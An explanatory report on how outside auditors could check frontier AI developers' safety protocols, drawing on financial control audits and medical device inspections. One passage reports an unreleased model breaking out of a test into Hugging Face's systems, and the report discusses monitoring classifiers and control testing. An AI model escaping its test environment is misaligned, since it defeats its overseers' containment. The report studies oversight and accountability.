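# Third-party audits of AI developers' safety protocols, and whether they fit models that change after release

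## What does it mean to audit a safety protocol?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Legislators define the term more precisely, by the computing power a company uses and the revenue it earns. Many frontier developers publish a safety protocol, a document in which the company commits to how it will test, safeguard and release its models. Companies and legislators more often call it a safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

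The staff who carry out a company's safety protocol know whether the company keeps to it. Customers, governments and rival developers mostly don't, and the company's own board may not either. Illinois legislators and the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord have now turned to outside auditors to check compliance, as finance and medicine did long before.

### What a protocol contains

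Most protocols start from the harms the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, includes among these harms a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts the risks into cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

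For each kind of harm, the developer then sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the developer must give the public stronger protection. OpenAI's middle tier for weapons, for instance, covers models that give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Some risks don't have usable thresholds yet, and OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory.

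Staff then run evaluations before release to find out whether a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompting can bring out abilities that the testers missed.

A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards to limit the harm it can do: refusals the developer has trained into it, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of its use. It also needs security, above all for its weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters.

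Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and more ambitious protocol, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The protocol has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it did so because the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

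Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, shows how these parts fit together. One of its thresholds is an AI system that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving existing protections, which include classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations) at least as robust as its first classifiers, exemptions only for trusted users, continual attempts to break its own defences, and security controls. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether the risk assessment is good enough.

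Before testing anything, an auditor has to separate a safety protocol's commitments from its aspirations, because much of such a document is less binding than it looks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments."

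### Audits, evaluations, inspections and certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

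A model evaluation measures the model. Testers give it biology questions or hacking tasks and score the answers. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for measuring organisations too.) An auditor may read the scores and rerun some of the tests, but must also find out whether the company ran the test it had promised, on the model it released, before the release date, and what it did about the result.

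An inspection is a check of a place or product on a particular day, often by an official with a legal right to enter. A food inspector can find that a restaurant's fridge is too warm one morning. Finding out whether the fridge was cold all year requires reading the temperature log and judging whether to believe it, which is closer to an audit.

An audit can result in a certificate, a document in which a certifying body states that an organisation has met a published standard. The certificate covers only what that standard covers. Anthropic, for example, holds one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A customer can infer from it that the company manages its information security in a recognised way, but not whether its models would help someone build a weapon.

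Usage of "audit" is not settled. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" when a company checks itself against its own voluntary commitments, and keep "audit" for legal obligations and more formal procedures. Both are compliance audits in the broad sense, meaning outside checks of whether an organisation does what its protocol or the law requires.

### Keeping to a protocol, and having a good one

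Suppose a developer's whole commitment on biological weapons is that, before each release, staff will ask the model fifty multiple-choice questions and a vice-president will sign the score sheet. If the company releases four models in a year and gives the auditor four signed score sheets, all dated before release, it has fully complied with that commitment.

A company can follow its safety protocol without protecting anyone. Suppose the protocol requires the company to test each model with a set of questions before release, but sets no score that would stop the release. The questions might also be too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Finding these flaws requires an adequacy review, an outside judgement of whether the protocol would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it. A compliance auditor, who checks only whether the company followed the protocol,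 needs access and patience. An adequacy reviewer also needs a view on how dangerous the models are and how much danger is tolerable, and experts disagree about both.

A developer can break its own policy without creating much risk. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. That seems right for the late evaluations. The missing techniques matter more, because a test that understates a model's ability can let the model cross a threshold unnoticed, though Anthropic thought a large understatement was unlikely.

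Anthropic then lengthened the interval from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing made the testing worse. That reason is sensible, but under the new rule an identical delay a year later would not have been a lapse. A compliance finding therefore depends on the version of the protocol in force at the time, and the company being audited writes the protocol.

Anthropic's current policy separates checking compliance from assessing the company's reasoning about risk. About once a year, the company must commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In a separate review of the company's Risk Reports, external reviewers judge how strong the reasoning is, state where they disagree with the key claims and recommend ways to reduce the risk. This second review is much closer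 to an adequacy review, but it is required only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the conclusion, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the board, requests it. In other cases, Anthropic describes external review as a practice it is working toward.

An incident at OpenAI shows why both compliance audits and adequacy reviews are needed. In 2026, one of the company's unreleased models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A compliance auditor would have checked whether the company's rules required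 monitoring for that model. If they did not, the auditor would have had nothing to report, and only an adequacy reviewer would have had grounds to object.

Compliance audits are still useful, because an adequacy review evaluates the written protocol, not whether anyone follows it. Homewood and colleagues also cite research finding that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from their managers.

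### Controls and degrees of assurance

A sentence such as "we will monitor our most capable models" is too vague to test. As one remedy, Homewood and colleagues discuss translating the protocol into controls and checking them one at a time. A control is a specific procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a failure, such as a sign-off before release or a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents.

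The monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident is a good example because the company gave figures for it. Constantin reports that classifiers sample every token (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at or above a capability level it calls Sol.

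An auditor can assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control like this. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people and machines carried it out as written. The auditor would ask whether the classifiers can recognise an attempted break-in, and whether half an hour is soon enough given how much an AI agent can do in that time. Operating effectiveness is whether the company carried out the control as written throughout a period. The auditor would want a list of every training run above the Sol level, evidence that the classifiers were on for each run, and the times of the alerts.

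A control can fail in design or in operation without failing in both. If engineers switch off an excellent classifier for a fortnight to save computing power, it fails in operation. The vice-president's signature in the earlier example operated as designed all year, but the design was worthless.

Auditors also state how sure they are, and the two standard levels are limited and reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor typically states that they found nothing to suggest the company's account is wrong. Reasonable assurance requires much more evidence, and the auditor states that the account is right in all important respects. This is still not certainty, because auditors work from samples.

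Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four levels for AI. At the lowest, which they call limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, with access to several versions of the model and a small amount of internal information. The second level takes months or longer and adds internal documents, decision records and interviews with staff across the company. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The upper two levels aim to catch deception too, but were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

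### A model's life, and the auditor's difficulty

To make a model, a developer first uses computers to adjust its weights on a large body of text and other data, usually followed by rounds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes three stages around this training: research, when the company keeps models in isolated test environments; internal deployment, when its own staff use them; and external deployment, when customers do. The pre-release tests in a safety protocol take place before external deployment.

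A model can change after release. The developer, or a customer with permission, may fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new data and changes its behaviour. Even if the weights stay the same, the deployment conditions can change. These are everything around the model in use, including its instructions, tools, filters, permissions, users and scale. Brundage and colleagues point out that switching on one new tool or relaxing one filter can materially alter how easy a system is to misuse. A developer also tends to maintain many versions at once, some of them built for a single customer, so an auditor may have examined only one of several.

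The protocols that auditors check against also change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on updated definitions of two capability thresholds. OpenAI announced the same month that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. An auditor covering that year would have to work out which text was in force each week.

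An auditor reports on a period that is already over. In accounting this is tolerable, because last year's accounts don't change. For AI systems, Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". For example, an auditor's March 2027 report could be right about every control and release in 2026, but by June the people relying on it may be using a model the auditor never saw.

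## How do financial auditors test whether procedures are followed?

Accountants in the United States have about twenty years of practice at testing whether companies follow their own written procedures under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and other firms. Section 404 of the act requires the managers of a listed company to assess each year whether the controls meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts are working. The accounting firm that audits the accounts must then report on the managers' assessment, although many smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from this outside check.

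The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that Congress set up in the same act, writes the rules for this audit and inspects the firms that carry it out. Its standard for auditing controls, *AS 2201*, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance about whether the company has a "material weakness", a flaw in its controls that could let a serious error into the published accounts. One material weakness is enough for the auditor to conclude that the controls are ineffective.

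The auditor's opinion on a company's controls covers only the last day of its financial year. The auditor has to see a control working for long enough to judge it, but that can be less than the full year. So a company whose payment controls were broken from January to September can repair them in October and still get a clean opinion, if the new controls have run long enough for the auditor to test them.

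### One control from start to finish

Suppose a publicly traded manufacturer requires a finance manager to check every supplier payment above $10,000 before it goes out. The manager must compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, check that the supplier is on an approved list, and approve the payment in the company's software. The clerk who entered the invoice can't also approve it. The company makes 8,000 of these payments a year.

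The auditor starts with the company's accounts and asks which figures could be badly wrong and how. For example, a clerk could invent a supplier and pay himself, or the company could record costs for goods that never arrived. The auditor spends the most time where a serious error or fraud is most likely, and can skip controls whose failure couldn't let a serious error through. The PCAOB tells auditors that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest mistakes.

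Next, the auditor chooses which controls to test. A large company has too many to test them all, and the PCAOB doesn't require it. If the manager's approval and a monthly review of spending would each catch a fake invoice, the auditor can test just one. The approval looks like the better choice here, because a monthly review would probably catch only large sums. In every audit, though, the auditor must also look at the attitudes of senior managers and whether the board oversees them properly, because an approval rule does little good if the chief executive can tell staff to ignore it.

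The auditor then usually does a walkthrough, which means following one real case through the whole procedure. They might trace a $40,000 payment for steel from the order, through the delivery record, invoice and approval, to the entry in the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, they ask the people involved what the procedure requires. They should also ask about situations beyond this payment, such as who approves invoices when the manager is on holiday or what happens if the delivery record is missing.

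A walkthrough is normally enough to assess design effectiveness. In this case, the auditor might find that the clerk can add new suppliers to the approved list without anyone checking. The manager could then follow the rule and still approve a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist.

If the design is sound, the auditor still has to find out whether the manager did the checks on the other 7,999 payments. The PCAOB describes four kinds of test, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

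- Inquiry: the auditor asks the manager how she approves payments.
- Observation: the auditor watches her approve some. She may well be more careful than usual.
- Inspection of records: the auditor looks up past payments and checks who approved each one, and when.
- Re-performance: the auditor takes the documents for a past payment and does the manager's comparison again.

The PCAOB doesn't accept inquiry alone as evidence that a control works. Inspection is better, but it can miss a lot. An approval in the software shows only that someone clicked a button, so an auditor who looks only for the approval won't notice that an invoice was for 500 tonnes of steel when the delivery record shows 50. The auditor would find the mismatch by re-performing the check, which means comparing the two documents.

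Auditors also can't infer from error-free accounts that a control works. The clerk may have made no mistakes that year, in which case nobody knows whether the manager would have caught one. The PCAOB wants auditors to test the control directly, and to vary their tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them. Managers must sign a statement that they have told the auditor about every deficiency they found. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor has to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

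### How many payments to check

An auditor faced with 8,000 approvals checks a sample rather than re-performing them all. In AS 2201, the PCAOB requires more evidence for riskier controls but leaves the sample size to the auditor's judgement. Simple probability shows how much assurance a sample with no failures gives.

Suppose the manager skips the check on a fraction p of payments. The chance that a payment drawn at random is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n such payments are all clean is (1 − p)^n. If the auditor tests n payments and finds no failures, their confidence that the failure rate is below p is:

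1 − (1 − p)^n

If an auditor checks 25 payments and finds no failures, they can be about 72% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. To be 95% confident, they need 59 payments with no failures. The table shows how quickly confidence falls when the auditor wants to rule out a lower failure rate.

| Clean cases | Confidence that the failure rate is below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
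| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 72% | 22% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would include at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this company's rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

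A sample of 59 payments is about as informative for a company that makes 800,000 payments as for one that makes 8,000. But a failure rate just under 5% would still mean nearly 400 unchecked payments a year at the manufacturer. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a failure could cost.

If the manager skipped the check on one of the 59 payments, the auditor's confidence that the rate of skipped checks is below 5% drops from 95% to about 80%. To allow for one failure and still reach 95%, the auditor would need to sample 93 payments. The PCAOB doesn't treat one failure as proof that a control is ineffective, since no control works perfectly, but the auditor has to consider what the failure implies.

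Random samples are also unlikely to catch someone who breaks the rule rarely and on purpose. If a clerk hides three fake invoices among the 8,000, a sample of 59 has about a 2% chance of including one of them.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws at random from a complete list of payments and that the control stays the same throughout the period. Suppose the manufacturer moves to new payment software on 1 October, and the auditor spreads the 59 payments evenly over the year. The auditor is then testing two controls, and only about 15 of the payments come from the new system. If all 15 are clean, they give just 54% confidence that the new system's failure rate is below 5%.

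Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who tested a control in the summer must decide how much more evidence to gather for the rest of the year, depending on the risk, how much of the year remains and whether anything important has changed. When the risk is low, asking the staff may be enough.

For a fully automated control, the auditor can sometimes rely on a test from an earlier year, a practice called benchmarking. They must confirm that the program hasn't changed since then and that the company still controls who can alter it. The auditor must still repeat the original test from time to time, because a control can stop working even if its program hasn't changed. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for a file with only positive amounts. The control is no longer effective once negative amounts appear in the file.

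### From deficiency to material weakness

When a control fails a test, the auditor has to decide how serious the failure is. The PCAOB uses "deficiency" for any flaw in a control's design or operation that stops staff from preventing or catching errors in time. A significant deficiency is important enough to deserve attention from those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness creates a reasonable possibility that staff will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to investors.

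Auditors grade a flaw by what could have gone wrong, whether or not it did. If the finance manager approved $60 million of payments over several months without looking at the delivery records, the auditor could find a material weakness even if every invoice was genuine. The auditor would first check for other controls that might have caught a serious error, such as a sufficiently detailed monthly review. Smaller flaws can also add up to a material weakness if they affect the same account. Some discoveries, such as fraud of any size by senior managers, are strong signs of a material weakness.

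An auditor who finds a material weakness must give an adverse opinion, which investors can read. The auditor reports a significant deficiency only to the company's managers and the board's audit committee, and tells the managers about anything smaller. A company can therefore receive a clean opinion even if the auditor has privately reported many problems. The PCAOB bars auditors from reporting that they found no deficiencies short of a material weakness, because they don't have to search for them.

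### Reports on technology companies

A cloud company's customers can't easily send in their own auditors, and the company wouldn't want thousands of them. Many technology companies therefore hire an accounting firm to examine their controls and share the resulting report with customers. This is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It covers security and, if the company chooses, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

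A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, typically several months to a year, and includes the auditor's tests and their results. Suppose a payroll company requires two engineers to approve every change to its software. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor might read the rule and check that the system has a step for two approvals. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, they would also sample the changes made in those months and check each for both approvals.

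The PCAOB makes the same distinction for the reports that financial auditors use when a supplier handles part of a listed company's bookkeeping. A report without tests of operation gives auditors no evidence that the supplier's controls operated effectively. Even with a fuller report, they must check which services and months it covers, and ask about later changes if that period ends long before the company's year end. They must also check whether the supplier's controls depend on the customer doing something. For example, a payroll company may protect its data well but still rely on each customer to report promptly when an employee leaves.

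### How often auditors fall short

PCAOB inspectors check auditors' work by reviewing the files of selected audits. In the most serious type of deficiency, the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, put the rate of such deficiencies in 2025 inspections at 8% for the four largest firms combined. The rate was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. At the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, it was about a third.

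The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 12% in 2020, 26% in 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). The average across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected was higher, at 46% in 2023 and 39% in the following round. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

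These figures don't show what share of all audits are deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits and found three deficient. The inspectors picked 48 audits because of particular risks and 12 at random, and a specialist team chose the other four. All three deficient audits came from the risk-based selection, which is mildly reassuring about the rest of Deloitte's work. But by the formula above, finding no deficiencies in 12 random audits gives only 46% confidence that fewer than 5% of all its audits are deficient.

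An audit can also be deficient when the accounts are accurate. At one consumer goods company, Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and it used too small a sample in some of its other revenue tests. The PCAOB did not classify any of the three opinions as incorrect, and the prices may have been right, but Deloitte gave its opinion without enough evidence.

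Part of the latest improvement may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on a Columbia Law School site, puts the odds that the drop from 20% to 8% was random variation at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The article suggests that the inspectors have become more lenient, or that someone above them removed findings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication.

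The author admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Other explanations are possible, and the PCAOB itself cautions against comparing years because its inspectors look at a different mix of audits each time. Still, the PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement but had nothing similar for this larger one. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that represents the profession, treats the falling rates as a sign of meaningful progress, but also stresses that inspections do not assess a firm comprehensively. If so, a firm's rate, whether low or high, is weak evidence of the quality of its work.

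### Whether the audits improve the accounts

Even a well-run audit of controls might make little difference to the accuracy of a company's accounts. The SEC is reconsidering which companies should need one. The requirement currently applies generally to companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands, apart from many with low revenue and many in their first five years after listing. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), proposed in May, would keep the requirement only for companies in the largest category. The SEC estimates that this would newly exempt 26.7% of the companies that report to it, according to *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

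The SEC accepts that the audit makes managers' statements about their own controls more reliable and can reveal material weaknesses that managers overlooked or described as less serious. It weighs these benefits against the cost, which is higher for small companies relative to their size.

Opponents of an earlier plan to relax the rule pointed to the number of companies reporting ineffective controls. Between 2014 and 2018, an average of 40.1% of companies in the smallest category reported them, against 8.8% in the middle category and 4.1% in the largest, according to Governance Intelligence's *CII criticizes dropping smaller company ICFR auditor attestations*. Only the smallest companies were exempt from the outside audit. The audit may explain the difference, but small companies also have fewer accountants and poorer computer systems, and might have had weaker controls with or without it.

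The number of reported weaknesses is an awkward measure of an audit's effect, because an audit could lower it by pushing companies to fix their controls or raise it by exposing flaws that managers had missed. A better test would compare how often similar companies just above and just below the size limit later had to correct their published accounts.

### Undetected fraud and sudden failure

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of cash on its books probably did not exist. EY had given its accounts clean opinions for years. The American rules on auditing controls did not apply to Wirecard, so the case is mainly evidence about audits of accounts. Brundage and colleagues conclude that financial audits in general have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They also note that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about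 auditors who tick boxes and risk missing larger problems.

Auditors say their opinions offer reasonable assurance, not a guarantee against fraud. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between that assurance and what the public believes it is getting. The PCAOB requires every opinion on controls to warn that controls may fail to prevent or detect misstatements. They can fail because people make mistakes, senior managers override them, or staff work together to get around them. If the manufacturer's clerk, finance manager and warehouse supervisor all agree to fake a delivery, the invoice, order and delivery record will match, and the payment will pass even when the auditor re-performs the check.

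This is a fair point about collusion inside a company, but it is less convincing as a defence of the Wirecard audits, because an auditor can ask a bank directly whether an account exists and how much it holds. Getting evidence from outside the company is an ordinary part of auditing, and the PCAOB has a separate standard for it.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023, about two weeks after KPMG gave it a clean opinion. Depositors had rushed to withdraw their money after the bank sold bonds at a large loss. Auditors reply that an opinion is not a forecast. KPMG's opinion covered the end of 2022, and the standard wording for opinions on controls includes a caution that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. A bank can also report a dangerous position accurately. Auditors of its controls check whether the figures are reliable,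 and leave investors and regulators to judge whether the bank has taken on too much risk.

That reply is right about controls, but it omits a duty US auditors have when they audit a company's accounts. They must warn investors if they have substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for the next year, and KPMG gave no such warning.

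## How do outside auditors test procedures in medicine?

Financial auditors work mostly from documents. Auditors in medicine can also check the documents against a product or a patient. They do this particularly at hospitals and at companies that make medical devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants.

### Device makers

Many medical device makers follow ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management systems. A quality management system is the set of written procedures a company uses to design, make and sell its products, plus the records that show it followed them. The procedures cover how the company chooses suppliers, controls design changes, checks finished devices, handles complaints and corrects the causes of faults. A company that makes pacemaker wires has to work out how strong they must be, write down that requirement and check that its wires meet it, because ISO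 13485 doesn't specify the strength.

In the European Union, most medical devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a government has authorised to assess them. The manufacturer chooses its notified body. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the manufacturer every year and also reviews the technical files of a sample of its devices, according to *Surveillance and post-certification monitoring activities* by RISE, a Swedish notified body. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes a rule that auditors must also arrive unannounced at least once every five years. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires them to check that sampled devices match their technical documentation.

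In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends its own investigators to inspect device manufacturers. A rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 incorporates ISO 13485 into American law, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). FDA doesn't visit every year. Its manual for investigators, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), sets priorities by risk. Companies awaiting approval for a high-risk device come first, followed by those with a known problem, then companies that FDA has never inspected and that make the highest-risk devices. Makers of the lowest-risk devices get no routine visits.

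The manual divides a quality system into six areas, including design, purchasing, production and the control of changes. If a company has an acceptable record, the investigator must examine at least one element in each area. At a company's first inspection, the investigator examines a set list of more than 20 elements.

FDA's previous inspection guide contained sampling tables. Under the new manual, investigators choose records using their knowledge of the product's risks, and in most cases look at more than one record. A good investigator can find more this way, but FDA can't attach a confidence level to the result, whereas a financial auditor who tests 59 randomly chosen payments can. The approach also depends heavily on investigators' expertise. *QMSR is live*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes an expert who worries that FDA may have lost a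 number of specialised inspectors in the past year.

The FDA separates compliance from adequacy, much as Anthropic's policy does. FDA investigators can cite a company for ignoring its own design procedures, but under the agency's manual, they cannot cite it for an unsafe design. They must pass that concern to the FDA staff who review devices, so the same agency is responsible for checking both compliance and adequacy.

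FDA also has far more power than an accounting firm. *FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (Masley-Joseph, 2026) lists the agency's possible responses to serious violations, which include warning letters, fines, product seizures and prosecution. If a device maker refuses an FDA inspection, the law treats its devices as adulterated, whereas a financial auditor can only withdraw when a company won't cooperate.

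### From a complaint back to the factory

Suppose a hospital finds that an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein at a set rate, gave a patient a painkiller at four times the correct rate. The patient stopped breathing but survived. The manufacturer must report serious injuries to FDA, so an investigator can read about the case before she visits the factory. In its manual, FDA tells investigators to look at injury reports, recalls and complaints when deciding what to examine.

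At the factory, she might trace the pump like this:

1. She reads the company's complaint file to see whether anyone examined the pump and whether the company reported the injury on time. She also looks for similar complaints that it decided not to report.
2. She uses the pump's serial number to find its production record, which lists its parts and test results. The pump passed its final test, but its valve came from a new supplier.
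3. She checks the purchasing records to see how the company approved that supplier.
4. She asks for the record of the change. The company's procedure says engineers must retest the flow rate whenever they change the valve. An engineer signed the form, but there are no test results.
5. She asks what the company has done about the other 600 pumps with the new valve, and whether it has warned the hospitals that use them.

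The missing test is a clear violation. The investigator would also ask whether the company should have gone back to FDA before selling the altered pump, as it must if a change could significantly affect safety. FDA has separate arrangements for AI devices that change after approval.

This is like a financial walkthrough in reverse, except that the auditor follows a particular case because someone was injured. Choosing cases this way helps a lot when failures are rare, because a random sample would probably miss a handful of faulty pumps among thousands, just as it would miss the clerk's fake invoices. A complaint can lead the investigator directly to a faulty pump.

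However, a case chosen this way doesn't show how often the procedure fails. The engineer may have skipped one test or dozens, and the investigator would need to look at other changes to find out. The method also depends on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the device.

An auditor can avoid that last problem by starting from a finished device, such as a pump from the warehouse, then opening it and comparing its parts with the technical file. If the file lists one valve and the pump contains another, something has gone wrong, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

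### The PIP breast implants

In 2010, the French authorities established that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had made breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was PIP's notified body and had been auditing PIP's quality system since the late 1990s.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In that period, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined.

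An audit like this can show that a company has good procedures and that its staff can produce the matching paperwork. It is poorly suited to catching a company that leaves the material it actually uses out of its records and has time to prepare for each visit. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that he had ordered his staff to deceive the auditors.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. This is plausible. If each implant contains 300 grams of gel, a company that makes 100,000 implants a year needs 30 tonnes. If it has invoices for only ten tonnes of approved gel, the auditor should ask what it used for the rest. A company could forge its invoices, but the auditor could check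 them with the supplier. Testing the gel in a few implants would have been more direct.

German courts rejected Schmitt's claim twice. The appeal court considered regular, announced visits enough unless something suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the law required.

The EU court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty, under the law at the time, to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim compensation from them.

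The duty to act on evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an auditor who announces every visit and never opens a device is unlikely to find much.

The European Commission had already recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers or their key suppliers. DQS, another notified body, writes in its *CE marking notes on handling unannounced audits* that the recommendation called for at least one visit every three years. The EU's 2017 regulation made these visits compulsory, but only once every five years.

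In December 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing these rules. Notified bodies would carry out unannounced audits only when they had a specific reason, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Surveillance audits could take place every two years instead of annually where this is justifiable, according to Casus Consulting's *MDR IVDR reform proposal COM(2025)1023*. The changes would save manufacturers money, but limiting unannounced audits would bring back part of the arrangement that failed with PIP, in which auditors had no duty to visit unannounced unless they already suspected something.

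In June 2026, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, made a counter-proposal in its *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026). Every manufacturer would start with intensive surveillance. The notified body could reduce it after three years without serious incidents, major violations or other warning signs, and again after six. It could increase surveillance immediately if a problem appeared, including after a credible tip from an employee. Team-NB's members sell audits, so they have an interest in keeping them frequent, but the idea is sensible. However, a company that hides its problems well would also earn lighter scrutiny. The EU's member states were still negotiating the Commission's proposal in June, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

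### Hospital surveys and the tracer method

American hospitals must pass regular inspections, known as surveys, to receive payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. A hospital can have a state agency carry out the survey or pay a private accreditor to do it. About 75% choose an accreditor, according to *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018).

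Accreditors must visit hospitals at least every three years. The largest, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market and arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months. A newer competitor, DNV, visits annually. Lam and colleagues report that hospitals under state review can expect an unannounced visit each year.

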